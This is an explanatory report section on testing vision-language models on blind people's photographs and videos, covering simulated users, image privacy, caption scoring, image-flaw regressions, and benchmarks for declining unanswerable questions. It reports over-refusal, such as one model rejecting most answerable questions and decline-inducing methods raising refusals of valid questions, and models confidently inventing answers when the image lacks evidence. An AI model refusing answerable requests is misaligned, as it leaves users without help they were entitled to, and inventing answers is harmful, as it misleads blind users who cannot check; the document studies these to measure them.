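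Because of how the team chose the tasks, the simulated success rate averages 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was therefore almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. Both comparisons used the same simulated users, which had no instructions to imitate either dialect, so the study shows the risk of using a generic simulated user but not how well a tailored one would do. The success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one model and 75.9% with another.

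Information about real people makes simulators more accurate. *SimulatorArena* (2025) draws on 909 conversations between 107 people and AI assistants. Giving the simulator a profile of the user raised the correlation between its ratings of the assistants and people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. Chen cites an earlier study of 40 people with low vision, in which giving GPT-4o one example of a person's answers raised its agreement with that person from 0.59 to 0.70. Evaluators have to recruit people to get such information, so simulation can extend a study of real users but can't replace it.

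Many developers don't compare their simulated users with real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) says direct comparisons are scarce, and *PersonaEval* (2026), a tool for testing chatbots and websites with simulated users, leaves them to future work. Simulated users are still useful for finding bugs, since a failure that occurs with an easy user will probably occur with a difficult one. But a high success rate with simulated users is weak evidence that real users will succeed.

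### Private content that people need to read

Real photographs often contain private information, and the obvious precaution is to delete those that do. In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues examined 13,626 VizWiz photographs that the public question-answering dataset had left out because they came without a question or seemed to show something private. They marked 8,862 private regions, including faces, letters, computer screens and pill bottles, in 5,537 of these images. Those 5,537 images made up about 12% of all the photographs users had agreed to share.

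Photographers included much of this private content deliberately. Of the private images, 1,403 came with a question, and 875 of those questions (62%) were about the private content. The share was 98% for pregnancy tests, 83% for pill bottles and boxes, 81% for letters and 75% for credit cards. Most faces appeared by accident, and the team could have removed about 81% of them without making the question unanswerable.

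Deleting every private image therefore leaves real needs untested. The 875 questions are only about 2.6% of the questions in the two datasets, but they include some where a wrong answer would do the most harm. They also involve more reading. "What does this say?" makes up 4% of them, compared with 1% of the questions in the public dataset, so a model that reads printed labels badly would score higher on the public test than it should. Gurari and colleagues add that the true need is probably greater, since many people avoid sharing private information even if they want help with it.

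Masking only partly solves the problem. The team replaced the private regions with computer-generated filler before releasing the images. Developers can still use these images to train software that warns users about private content, but the filler covers the answers to the 875 questions. An evaluator could keep the originals on a secure computer and run the model there, or ask volunteers to photograph dummy letters and pill bottles with invented names. The dummies would test reading and framing without exposing anyone's private information, though volunteers might photograph them more carefully than their own mail.

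Proper consent is harder to obtain from blind photographers than from sighted ones. VizWiz users agreed to terms that allowed the release of their photographs once identifying information had been removed. *AccessShare* (2024) raises the problem that a blind person who wants to check an image before sharing it needs a way to do so without sight. A description of each image would help, but if a model writes it, it may miss identifying information, such as a letter in the background.

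### Video from Be My Eyes

The largest potential source of new material is Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers by live video. It had 700,000 users in October 2024, when Be My Eyes (2024) announced that it would supply video to Microsoft for training AI models. Microsoft's *Disability data* says that the videos include objects, lighting and framing that represent blind people's experience, and that the company will use them to improve scene descriptions. In February 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced a similar agreement with Meta, for its AI glasses and for "general tasks".

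Both agreements exclude images and responses from Be My AI, the app's automatic description service. Be My Eyes removes names, account details and other identifying information from the metadata (the information stored with each video). The announcements don't mention removing faces or letters from the picture. Users can opt out and still use all of the app. An opt-out system collects more video than an opt-in system, but it includes people who never noticed the choice and leaves out those who care most about privacy.

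Videos that a company has used for training can't fairly test its models, because a model may do well by memorizing them. Holding back some clips is not enough if other clips from the same person went into training, since they may show the same mug on the same table. Massiceti and colleagues avoided this in ORBIT by putting each person in only one group, with 44 people for training, 17 for testing and 6 for adjusting the models. This division is fair, but the test is still small, because if results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, 17 people can't provide more information than 85 independent inputs, however much they film.

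Be My Eyes could withhold some users' videos from every company's training and let an independent evaluator test on them. Neither announcement mentions such a reserve, and the Microsoft terms might prevent the company from using its copy this way, since they prohibit "any other non-training purposes". With a public dataset, evaluators can't easily rule out that a developer trained on it. Karamolegkou and colleagues, for example, tested newer models on 1,069 ORBIT clips from 51 participants, but anyone has been able to download ORBIT since 2021. The safest test uses new recordings from people whose videos no developer has had.

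## Scoring current vision-language models on blind people's product photographs

Scoring a model on photographs requires a correct answer for each photograph and a rule for marking the model's output. Garg and colleagues chose both when they tested four VLMs on VizWiz pictures of packaged products. They published their prompt, data and many of the captions, so outsiders can check how much the scores depend on their choices.

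### Building the answer key

Using crowd workers' votes, the team had identified 2,599 clean and 5,432 flawed photographs with text in them. Four researchers reviewed them all and kept those showing a single packaged product. They left out books, CDs, clothes, banknotes and computer screens, which are hard to verify from a picture, and removed any clean photograph with even slight blur or lens flare. This left 729 clean and 1,696 flawed photographs.

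For each product, the researchers recorded a generic name, a brand and a variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". They could consult the crowd workers' captions and search the web for pictures of the packaging, and a second researcher checked every label. They dropped a photograph if they couldn't agree on the product or if it showed only a barcode. This left 1,130 flawed photographs and 1,859 photographs in total. Labelling the flawed photographs alone took the four researchers more than three months, and they still couldn't reliably label expiry dates or ingredients, which blind users also want to know.

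Each model then captioned every photograph once. The team chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because the three tools that its survey respondents used most for this purpose (Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT) all ran on GPT-4-class models. The other commercial model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B are open models, so people can run them on their own hardware without sending private photographs to a company. The team ran these two in a compressed form, which may have slightly reduced their accuracy.

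Asking for a caption has one advantage over asking multiple-choice questions, which is that the request contains no clues to the product. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models given only the question and answer options, without the picture, still got 49% to 60% right.

### Marking 7,436 captions by hand

Most work on AI assistance for blind people marks answers with software that measures their overlap with a reference text, according to *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This method can score a wrong caption above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "a can of Great Value light red kidney beans". The wrong caption "a can of Great Value light red tomatoes" shares seven of its eight words with the reference, while the correct caption "kidney beans from Great Value, light red variety" shares only six of eight.

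Overlap scores can also hide large differences in accuracy between models. Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, tested two small open models on 50 VizWiz questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 60.2% accurate and Gemma3-4B 37.6%, but they scored 87.5 and 83.7 out of 100 on a measure based on how many letters must be added or deleted to match the reference answer.

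The reference captions were also a problem. Garg and colleagues found that the crowd workers who wrote them for the VizWiz photographs often disagreed about what a product was and how much detail to give, so a low score could mean a bad caption or a bad reference. Some newer metrics use a model to compare the caption with the photograph itself, but the blur that caused errors in the captioning model may cause errors in the scoring model too.

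The team decided against using a VLM as the judge because such judges can be too lenient about small errors, such as "Diet Coke" for "Coke Zero". Zhao and colleagues have since tested seven judges on answers to questions about video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. They used a model to plant one of 12 kinds of error in a good answer, then asked each judge to name the kind, with two guesses allowed. The best judge, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.6% of the time. Answers that left out something important in the video were among the hardest to diagnose, so VLM judges may also be poor at marking captions that omit a product's flavour.

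In an easier test, the judge had to detect an error without naming its type. It saw a good reference answer and a damaged copy of it, in both orders, and GPT-5.4 picked the reference both times in 65.4% of cases. When GPT-5.4's own answer to the same question replaced the damaged copy, it chose its own in 94.2% of cases, though some of those answers may have been as good as the reference.

Automatic marking may still work for product captions. These judges had no reference answers, and checking a caption against a verified brand and variety is an easier task. An evaluator could also correct the automatic marks using a random sample of human marks, as Kawano and colleagues propose.

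Garg and colleagues marked everything themselves. They hid the models' names and the flaw labels, and shuffled the photographs. A caption had to give the product, brand and variety. Spelling mistakes and synonyms ("soda" for "soft drink") were acceptable, but an error that changed the meaning made the caption wrong, such as reporting a 12-ounce can as a 12-pack. Before dividing up the work, the four researchers all marked the captions for 50 photographs and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

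$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the markers disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Theirs was 0.859, so they disagreed about 14% as much as chance would produce. After that, one person marked each caption and the group discussed any that seemed doubtful.

The published examples show some lenient scoring. Molmo's caption for a box of Honey Nut Cheerios named Kellogg's as the maker instead of General Mills, but it still passed, presumably because the answer key listed the brand as Cheerios. For another box of the same cereal, GPT-4.1 gave the net weight as 1 lb 5 oz and Gemini as 1 lb 1 oz. Both captions passed, though at least one of the weights must be wrong. The scores measure whether a model identified the product, so a caption can pass and still contain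 false details.

### What the models scored

The table gives the share of captions that passed. A flaw other than rotation counts as present if at least two of the five crowd workers reported it. Two researchers judged rotation again and counted it as present if it was more than 45 degrees from upright.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
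| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
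| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 got 11 of the 729 clean photographs wrong and 284 of the 1,130 flawed ones, so its error rate was about 17 times as high on the flawed photographs. The open models lost far more accuracy. Molmo was slightly more accurate than Llama on clean photographs but eight points less accurate on flawed ones, so a developer who compared them only on clean photographs would have chosen the worse model for blind users.

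Much of Molmo's trouble was with rotation. It identified about a third of the products in photos whose only flaw was rotation, compared with 71% for Llama. For the other three models, rotation alone was the least harmful of the three flaws. Rotation had hurt the ImageNet classifiers that Bafghi and Gurari tested more than blur or framing had. The two studies defined rotation differently, but evaluators should still be wary of assuming that a flaw that hurts one model will hurt another.

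Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably noise. GPT-4.1 did worse on photographs with blur and rotation than on those with all three flaws, but the first group has only 75 photographs, so the margin of error is about 11 points. The margins are somewhat wider than the usual formula gives because some photographs show the same item. Two, for example, are nearly identical shots of one box of Mucinex, a cough medicine.

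The wrong captions were often specific and plausible. In one photograph, the brand name on a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero was out of frame, and GPT-4.1 identified the drink as Dr Pepper Zero while the other three models identified it as Pepsi. GPT-4.1 identified a badly framed box of Corn Pops as corn flakes, Gemini as Cap'n Crunch, Llama as macaroni cheese, and Molmo as coffee creamer.

Models could also fill in missing letters correctly. When only "Tid" and "DS" were visible on a bag of detergent, GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly answered Tide Pods. An accuracy score gives a good inference like this the same credit as reading the whole name. To test whether correct answers came from the right part of a picture, Azim and colleagues hid different regions and checked which ones changed the answer. Those regions overlapped only partly with the ones people had marked as the source of the answer, though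 the team warns that the mismatch may be due to the software that divided up the pictures.

### Reading the regression

Flaws often occur together, so Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each one separately. This method works with odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 80%, for example, is odds of 4 to 1. For GPT-4.1 and an upright photograph, ignoring the shape and content of the label, the fitted equation is

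$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 3.64 - 2.14\,B - 1.86\,F + 1.19\,BF$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct caption, $B$ is 1 if the photograph is blurred and 0 if not, and $F$ does the same for poor framing.

With neither flaw, the odds of a correct answer are $e^{3.64} \approx 38$, an accuracy of 97.4%. Blur lowers the odds to $e^{3.64-2.14} \approx 4.5$, an accuracy of 81.7%. The team reports this as an 88% reduction in the odds, which here corresponds to a drop in accuracy of about 16 percentage points. The change in the error rate may be the most useful figure. Wrong captions became seven times as common, rising from 2.6% to 18.3%.

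If the photograph is both blurred and badly framed, all the terms apply:

$$3.64 - 2.14 - 1.86 + 1.19 = 0.83, \qquad p = \frac{e^{0.83}}{1 + e^{0.83}} \approx 70\%$$

The last term in the equation is the interaction, which allows two flaws together to lower accuracy by more or less than their separate effects imply. Without it, the equation would predict an accuracy of 41%, but GPT-4.1 scored 71.1%. The equation is less accurate for blur alone, predicting 82% when the model scored 78%, partly because it estimates some of the effects from all four models' data. A separate regression for GPT-4.1 gives 79%.

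Percentage changes in odds are a poor way to compare models. Blur alone lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 20 points and Llama's by 36, but in the separate regressions it cut GPT-4.1's odds of being right by 94% and Llama's by 84%, which makes GPT-4.1 look more fragile. GPT-4.1 started with very high odds, and a model that is right 98.5% of the time can lose most of its odds and still be right far more often than not.

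Garg and colleagues take the positive interaction to mean that once a picture is bad enough, further damage hardly matters. The table doesn't fully support this, since adding rotation to blur took Molmo from 51.7% to 18.7%. The selection of photographs could also produce a positive interaction by itself, because a photograph stayed in the test only if people could still identify the product. Many photographs with two severe flaws must have failed that requirement, and those that remained were probably milder cases.

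The regression also covers two features of the packaging. Rounded labels, as on tins, made no significant difference overall. Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, cut the odds of a correct caption by 43.5% when the photograph had no flaws. Molmo, for example, read "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. In badly framed photographs, a text panel instead raised the odds by about a third, perhaps because the small print can be the only clue to the product when the logo is out of view.

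### Whether the flaw or the photographer explains the loss

Blind people took all the photographs in this test, including the clean ones. If the models had failed because of something other than the flaws, such as unusual products or cluttered kitchens, they should have had trouble with the clean photographs too. GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of those. Even if it would have scored 100% on sighted people's pictures of the same products, other factors could account for at most 1.5 points of its loss, so the flaws explain the rest. Llama and Molmo scored lower on the clean photographs, so other factors could account for up to 13 or 14 points. The study can't measure their actual effect because it has no photographs by sighted people.

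This is a clear change from the older classifiers, which lost 31.6 points even on blind people's photographs labeled "no flaws". Some of the improvement comes from a stricter definition of "clean" and from testing only packaged products, most of which have their names printed on them. But the result suggests that, for this task, the best VLMs of 2025 had little trouble with ordinary homes and awkward angles.

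The clean and flawed photographs show different products, which weakens the comparison. About 12% of the flawed photographs include a large text panel, compared with 5% of the clean ones. The regression adjusts for that, but it can't adjust for how famous a brand is or how distinctive its packaging looks. Pairs of photographs of the same item are better evidence. In one of the two Mucinex photographs, the box is blurred and turned on its side, half of the "M" is out of the frame, and all four models failed to identify the medicine. In the other, the box is still blurred and sideways, but the whole "M" is visible, and three models identified it. An evaluator could get more such pairs by asking volunteers to photograph the same item several times.

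Image flaws are common in other people's photographs too. *SnapBench* (2026) checked 5,000 image-and-question pairs from a commercial search service and often found problems such as blur, poor light and glare in ordinary phone uploads. It also ranked 16 models by how well they handled artificial damage and, separately, real flawed uploads. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, which is encouraging for developers who want to rank models at low cost, but a similar ranking doesn't mean similar accuracy, as the ImageNet-C results showed.

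### How the selection and the prompt affect the scores

GPT-4.1's score of 74.9% excludes the worst photographs. The researchers first removed any that most crowd workers could not recognise. While preparing the answer key, they then dropped a third of the remaining flawed photographs (566 of 1,696), mostly because they could not establish what the product was. If GPT-4.1 had failed on all 566, its score would have been about 50%. Some of these photographs probably don't contain enough information for anyone to identify the product, so it would be unfair to count them all as the model's errors, but a blind person who sends one still doesn't find out what the product is.

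The four-vote rule for flaws also excluded many pictures with slight or debatable flaws. The models would presumably have done better on those, so this exclusion has the opposite effect on the score. Because of both exclusions, 74.9% is not an estimate of how often a blind user gets a correct answer. Estimating that would require a random sample of the pictures users send, including the unreadable ones.

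The exclusions left only products that people had managed to identify, so the photographs that GPT-4.1 got wrong contained enough evidence for a correct answer. The researchers are a demanding standard because they had plenty of time, the crowd workers' captions and a web search. But a model can also search the web, and the test didn't allow it to.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged guessing. It asked for the brand and variety, and told the models to avoid vague adjectives and not to mention blur or that an object was only partly visible. A model that followed these instructions could not warn the user that half the label was missing. GPT-4.1 came close to giving such a warning when it described a blurred pot of Yoplait yogurt as an aluminium can whose brand was not identifiable. The researchers marked this wrong, as they did Gemini's answer, a Godiva chocolate. Their rule was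 consistent, but under it, reporting that a brand is unidentifiable scores no better than inventing one.

The prompt's examples may also have caused errors. The prompt listed "plastic container" as a type of object, "prepared or frozen meal" as a type of product and Heinz as the first brand. Given a badly framed photo of a Honey Nut Cheerios box, Llama labeled it a plastic container holding a prepared meal made by Heinz. The model probably copied the examples when it couldn't read the box. An evaluator could check this by changing the examples and rerunning the test.

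A different prompt probably wouldn't have raised the accuracy scores much, because a refusal counts as wrong, but it might have turned some confident errors into useful warnings. But models tend to guess even without such instructions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that leading models usually attempt an answer when the evidence is present but degraded. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found the same tendency with ordinary photographs that lacked the necessary evidence.

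### What newer models have scored

Developers have since replaced all four models with newer ones. The team behind *HumanVQA* could no longer get access to one Gemini 2.5 model by November 2026 and used a Gemini 3.5 model for part of its work. Scores for the leading commercial models of 2026 on blind people's photographs are hard to find. The newer published results come mostly from small open models, several of which are themselves out of date:

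| Study | Models | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gemma3-4B | 50 VizWiz questions | 60.2% and 37.6% correct |
| *PAVE* | InternVL2.5-8B | "What" questions about blind people's videos | 44.9% correct, or 49.8% after extra training |
| *HalluPrism* | Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and two older models | 4,319 VizWiz questions | Answers less stable than on three other tests |

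Azim and colleagues used 50 questions, so their figures have a margin of error of about 14 points, and they used these figures only to choose models for further work. *PAVE* (2026) used videos from the EgoBlind collection to train models on answers rewritten to suit blind users. Its questions cover much more than products, so its scores aren't comparable with those for tins and packets.

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) tested the most recent models in the table in *HalluPrism*. They blurred, cropped and darkened each picture, added noise to it, and recorded how often the answer changed and how far the model's confidence shifted. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1, the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.30 on VizWiz, higher than on any of the other three tests, possibly because many VizWiz pictures are already so hard to read that a little more damage can change the answer. The score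 measures how unstable the answers are, not how many are correct, and Prakash and colleagues didn't compare good photographs with flawed ones.

Indirect evidence suggests that image flaws still matter. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.2, on describing scientific figures. Rotating a figure lowered the quality of the descriptions by an average of 19.4 points on a 100-point scale, while adding noise had almost no effect. Scientific figures are very different from product photographs, and the best model may have lost much less than the average, but both tasks depend on reading small, rotated text.

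Developers don't always report how well their models do on blind people's photographs. *Molmo2* (2026), which introduces the successor to Molmo, reports results on many image tests, including VQA 2.0, the standard set of questions about web photographs, but not VizWiz.

Today's leading models very likely do better than GPT-4.1 on flawed photographs, but how much better is unknown. GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% on the clean photographs and about 75% on the flawed ones, so almost all the room for improvement is on the flawed ones. Testing newer models would not take much work, because Garg and colleagues have released their photographs and labels, and each model would add only 1,859 captions to mark. With 1,130 flawed photographs, the margin of error on a score near 75% is about 2.5 points, small enough to detect a real improvement. Newer models may have trained on the public VizWiz photographs, so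 an evaluator should also label a few hundred new ones in the same way and check whether the models do equally well on those.

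## Testing whether a model declines when the image cannot support an answer

Garg and colleagues' scoring rule gave no credit for an honest refusal. To reward one, an evaluator must include questions that cannot be answered from the photograph and give credit for declining them. About 29% of VizWiz questions are of this kind.

### Asking the question, or asking whether it has an answer

An evaluator can ask the model a question about a photograph and see whether the model declines unprompted, which measures what a user would get. The evaluator can also ask directly whether the photograph contains enough information to answer the question. This measures whether the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones when prompted to check.

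He and Chen's VAD-R benchmark, from September 2026, has 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, about unedited photographs. The photographs come from a general collection called DOCCI, not from blind users. In 52% of the unanswerable cases the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% something hides it. Only 11% involve something outside the frame, whereas poor framing is the most common flaw in the VizWiz photographs, which blind users took. One AI model wrote the questions and another checked the unanswerable ones. A person who reviewed 100 of the test questions found 93 correctly labelled.

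The table gives results for the 300 test questions, as averages for eight open and three closed models and for four models separately.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined unprompted | Unanswerable questions flagged when asked directly | Answerable questions accepted when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models (average) | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Closed models (average) | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
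| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

Asking a model directly whether the image can support an answer makes a large difference, but it can also lead the model to reject answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught nearly every unanswerable question, partly because it rejected most questions, including 62% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4 mini did much better, judging about 90% of each kind correctly.

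Qwen3.6-27B's score is hard to interpret because He and Chen also used this model to check the unanswerable questions. It rejected 3,140 of the 4,066 candidates, so the test contains only those it had already judged unanswerable. The three closed models are their makers' cheaper versions, and the most capable ones may do better. The test has only 21 unanswerable questions about reading text or symbols, the task most like reading a product label. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined ten of them and GPT-5.4 mini declined six.

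### What the model's internal state contains

Before a VLM produces its first word, it converts the photograph and question into long lists of numbers, one list per layer of the network. He and Chen recorded these lists for questions with known labels. They averaged the lists for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, and used the line between the two averages as a scale:

$$z(x) = \frac{(h(x) - m)\cdot \hat{d}}{\sigma}$$

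Here $h(x)$ is the internal state for question $x$, $m$ is the midpoint between the answerable and unanswerable averages, $\hat{d}$ is the direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and $\sigma$ sets the units. A positive score means the question falls on the answerable side of the midpoint.

For the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen took the direction from prompts that asked about answerability and applied it to prompts that contained only the question. An answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one in 90% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But when given only the question, the model declined 13.3% of the unanswerable ones. He and Chen suspect that the information about answerability rarely affected the reply because training mostly rewards producing an answer. They did not test this explanation, and a network does not necessarily use a pattern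 that researchers can extract from it.

Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains the model to commit to a decision before it says anything else. The model first writes a letter for "answerable" or "unanswerable", then its reasoning, then the reply. Training has three main parts:

- A small classifier learns to read answerability from the later layers.
- The model incurs a penalty unless the correct letter beats the wrong one by a set margin.
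- It incurs another penalty unless the correct reply is clearly more likely after the correct letter than after the wrong one, which discourages replies that contradict the decision.

On VAD-R, this training raised the 3B model's share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 56.7% to 86.3%. The trained model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 86.7% of the answerable ones, and its scores on three general image tests fell by less than half a point. The gains were much smaller on other tests of declining. Correct decisions rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, not far above what guessing would achieve.

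He and Chen used VizWiz to train the model but not to test it. They added 1,703 unanswerable VizWiz questions to the training data and balanced them with answerable questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems. Every VizWiz photograph in the training data was therefore paired with a refusal, so the model could learn to decline whenever a picture looks like a blind person's photograph. The risk is smaller because the decision letter was not trained on these examples, but it remains. Testing the model on answerable VizWiz questions would show whether it learned to do this.

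In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states without retraining it. They split its internal activity into thousands of simpler features and found a few that were active when it correctly declined and a few that were active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened the first group and weakened the second while the model read the prompt. This worked best when the question did not fit the picture or the answer options did not fit the question, and less well when the only problem was that the correct option was missing. Together with Rep2Act's weak results on other tests, this suggests that models have no single internal signal for "unanswerable", and that any fix should be tested on each kind of missing evidence.

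### Clues that give the answer away

A model can sometimes do well on these tests without comparing the question with the picture. He and Chen checked older benchmarks by training classifiers that received only the question or only the image. For MM-UPD, a classifier given only the question and answer options predicted answerability correctly 90% of the time. For the part of TUBench about tables, a classifier given only the image was correct 99.7% of the time. The benchmark's makers had created the unanswerable questions by blanking out cells, so a model could pass by looking for blank cells.

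VAD-R has much less of this problem because He and Chen removed questions whose wording gave them away. Both classifiers then scored about 48%, no better than guessing.

In VizWiz, a dataset of blind people's photographs and their questions about them, questions about blurred photographs are unanswerable more often than questions about flawless ones. A model that declined every question about a blurred photograph would therefore seem somewhat able to recognize unanswerable questions, but it would also decline the 59% of those questions that had answers. An evaluator can detect this by including many answerable questions about blurred photographs and many unanswerable questions about sharp ones.

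### Unanswerable questions about blind people's videos

Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports an argument by Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen that AI assistants should speak up when they lack evidence. The research behind the article is the 2025 study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, which Søgaard co-wrote. (The article mentions 13 models, but the study lists 12.)

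This part of the study used 98 of the ORBIT videos and 882 questions about them. Some questions were descriptive, some were about where things were, and some were about things the video did not show. The correct reply to the last kind was that the video did not contain enough information. The seven models that could process video answered 7.7% to 17.7% of these correctly, compared with 56% to 78% of the descriptive questions. For example, when asked what a parcel said in a video that didn't show it, one model replied "Amazon". LLaVA-Video scored highest of the seven on the descriptive questions but lowest on the unanswerable ones.

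Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried telling the models to express uncertainty when necessary. Some improved a little on the unanswerable questions, and others began to express doubt about questions they could have answered.

The models in the study, all open and now fairly old, usually gave a definite answer when they should have declined. Søgaard says in the article that the hardest questions get the most confident answers, but the study's scores don't establish this, because they measure whether replies were correct, not how confident they sounded.

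### Scoring answers and refusals together

Suppose an evaluator has 100 photographs, each with a question, and 30 of the questions are unanswerable. Model A answers everything and gets 60 right. Model B declines 25 of the 30 unanswerable questions and 10 of the other 70. Of the 65 it answers, it gets 54 right and 11 wrong. Model A has the higher plain accuracy, 60% to 54%.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, use two other scores. Decision utility gives one point for a correct answer and one for declining an unanswerable question. Effective reliability, which they take from earlier work by Whitehead and colleagues, gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer:

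$$\text{utility} = R + D, \qquad \text{reliability} = R - cW$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers and $D$ is the number of unanswerable questions declined. The last column shows a program that declines everything.

| | Model A | Model B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 0 | 25 | 30 |
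| Answerable questions declined | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Decision utility | 60 | 79 | 30 |
| Reliability, penalty of 1 | 20 | 43 | 0 |
| Reliability, penalty of 10 | −340 | −56 | 0 |

Model B does better on both new scores. It has six fewer right answers but 29 fewer wrong ones, so its reliability is higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than 6/29, or about a fifth, of the value of a right answer. With a penalty of 10, though, both models score worse than a model that never answers. Model A is worth using only if the penalty is below 60/40 = 1.5, and Model B only if it is below 54/11, or about 4.9.

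Neither score is enough alone. A wrong answer and a needless refusal both score zero on utility, although naming the wrong medicine is far worse than declining to name it. Reliability doesn't distinguish declining an unusable photograph from declining a clear one. An evaluator should also publish the four counts, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

### Results on 512 VizWiz questions

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested nine small open models on 512 VizWiz questions, 346 answerable and 166 not. They were studying visual contrastive decoding, a technique meant to reduce invented answers. It runs the model on the original photograph and a noisy copy, then favours words that are more likely with the original than with the copy.

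The technique interferes with declining. If the prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" when it lacks evidence, the noisy copy usually raises the score of "unknown" more than the original does, and subtracting the noisy result cancels part of the instruction. Suppose the instruction raises the score of "unknown", relative to a particular answer, by 2 units with the original picture and by 3 with the noisy one. At the usual setting, the net effect is 2 + (2 − 3) = 1, half of what it would have been. Zhang, Jin and colleagues avoid this by leaving the instruction out of the comparison:

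$$s = g + \alpha\,(c_0 - r_0)$$

Here $g$ is a word's score with the original picture and the instruction. Without the instruction, the word's score is $c_0$ for the original picture and $r_0$ for the noisy one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. The instruction then keeps its full effect of 2 units.

The next table compares five of the models under an ordinary prompt and under a version of the new method that uses no picture in place of the noisy copy. The share of answerable questions that each model declined follows from the published precision and recall. Both scores are per 100 questions, and the penalty for an error is 1.

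| Model | Unanswerable declined, before and after | Answerable declined, after | Utility, before and after | Reliability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23%, 80% | 34% | 33.9, 37.9 | −31.4, −24.2 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25%, 90% | 58% | 27.6, 40.0 | −45.7, −9.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 11%, 76% | 28% | 32.7, 51.0 | −28.6, 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11%, 57% | 12% | 27.9, 35.7 | −38.1, −34.0 |
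| Qwen3-VL | 16%, 78% | 25% | 42.8, 52.8 | −6.6, 5.0 |

A program that declined everything would have a utility of 32.4 and a reliability of zero. With the ordinary prompt, two of the five models had lower utility, and all five had negative reliability. Even with the new method, only two had positive reliability. These results may understate the models' performance, because a correct answer can count as an error if its wording doesn't match what the crowd workers wrote.

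The improvement came with over-refusal. With the ordinary prompt, each of the five models had declined at most 2% of the answerable questions.

The new method also accounts for only part of the improvement, because the ordinary prompt contained no instruction to decline. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared methods under the same instruction using pictures of restaurant dishes. In that test, the version with the noisy copy changed the utility of these five models by between −2.4 and +3.6 points compared with the instruction alone. Changing the wording of the instruction had a larger effect, shifting utility by up to 9.3 points. An evaluator should therefore test a product with the exact prompt it will use.

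### When an answer is worth the risk

The penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the chance of being right is $p$, an answer is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, and declining is worth zero. Answering is better when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 10, the answer needs a 91% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 100, a 99% chance.

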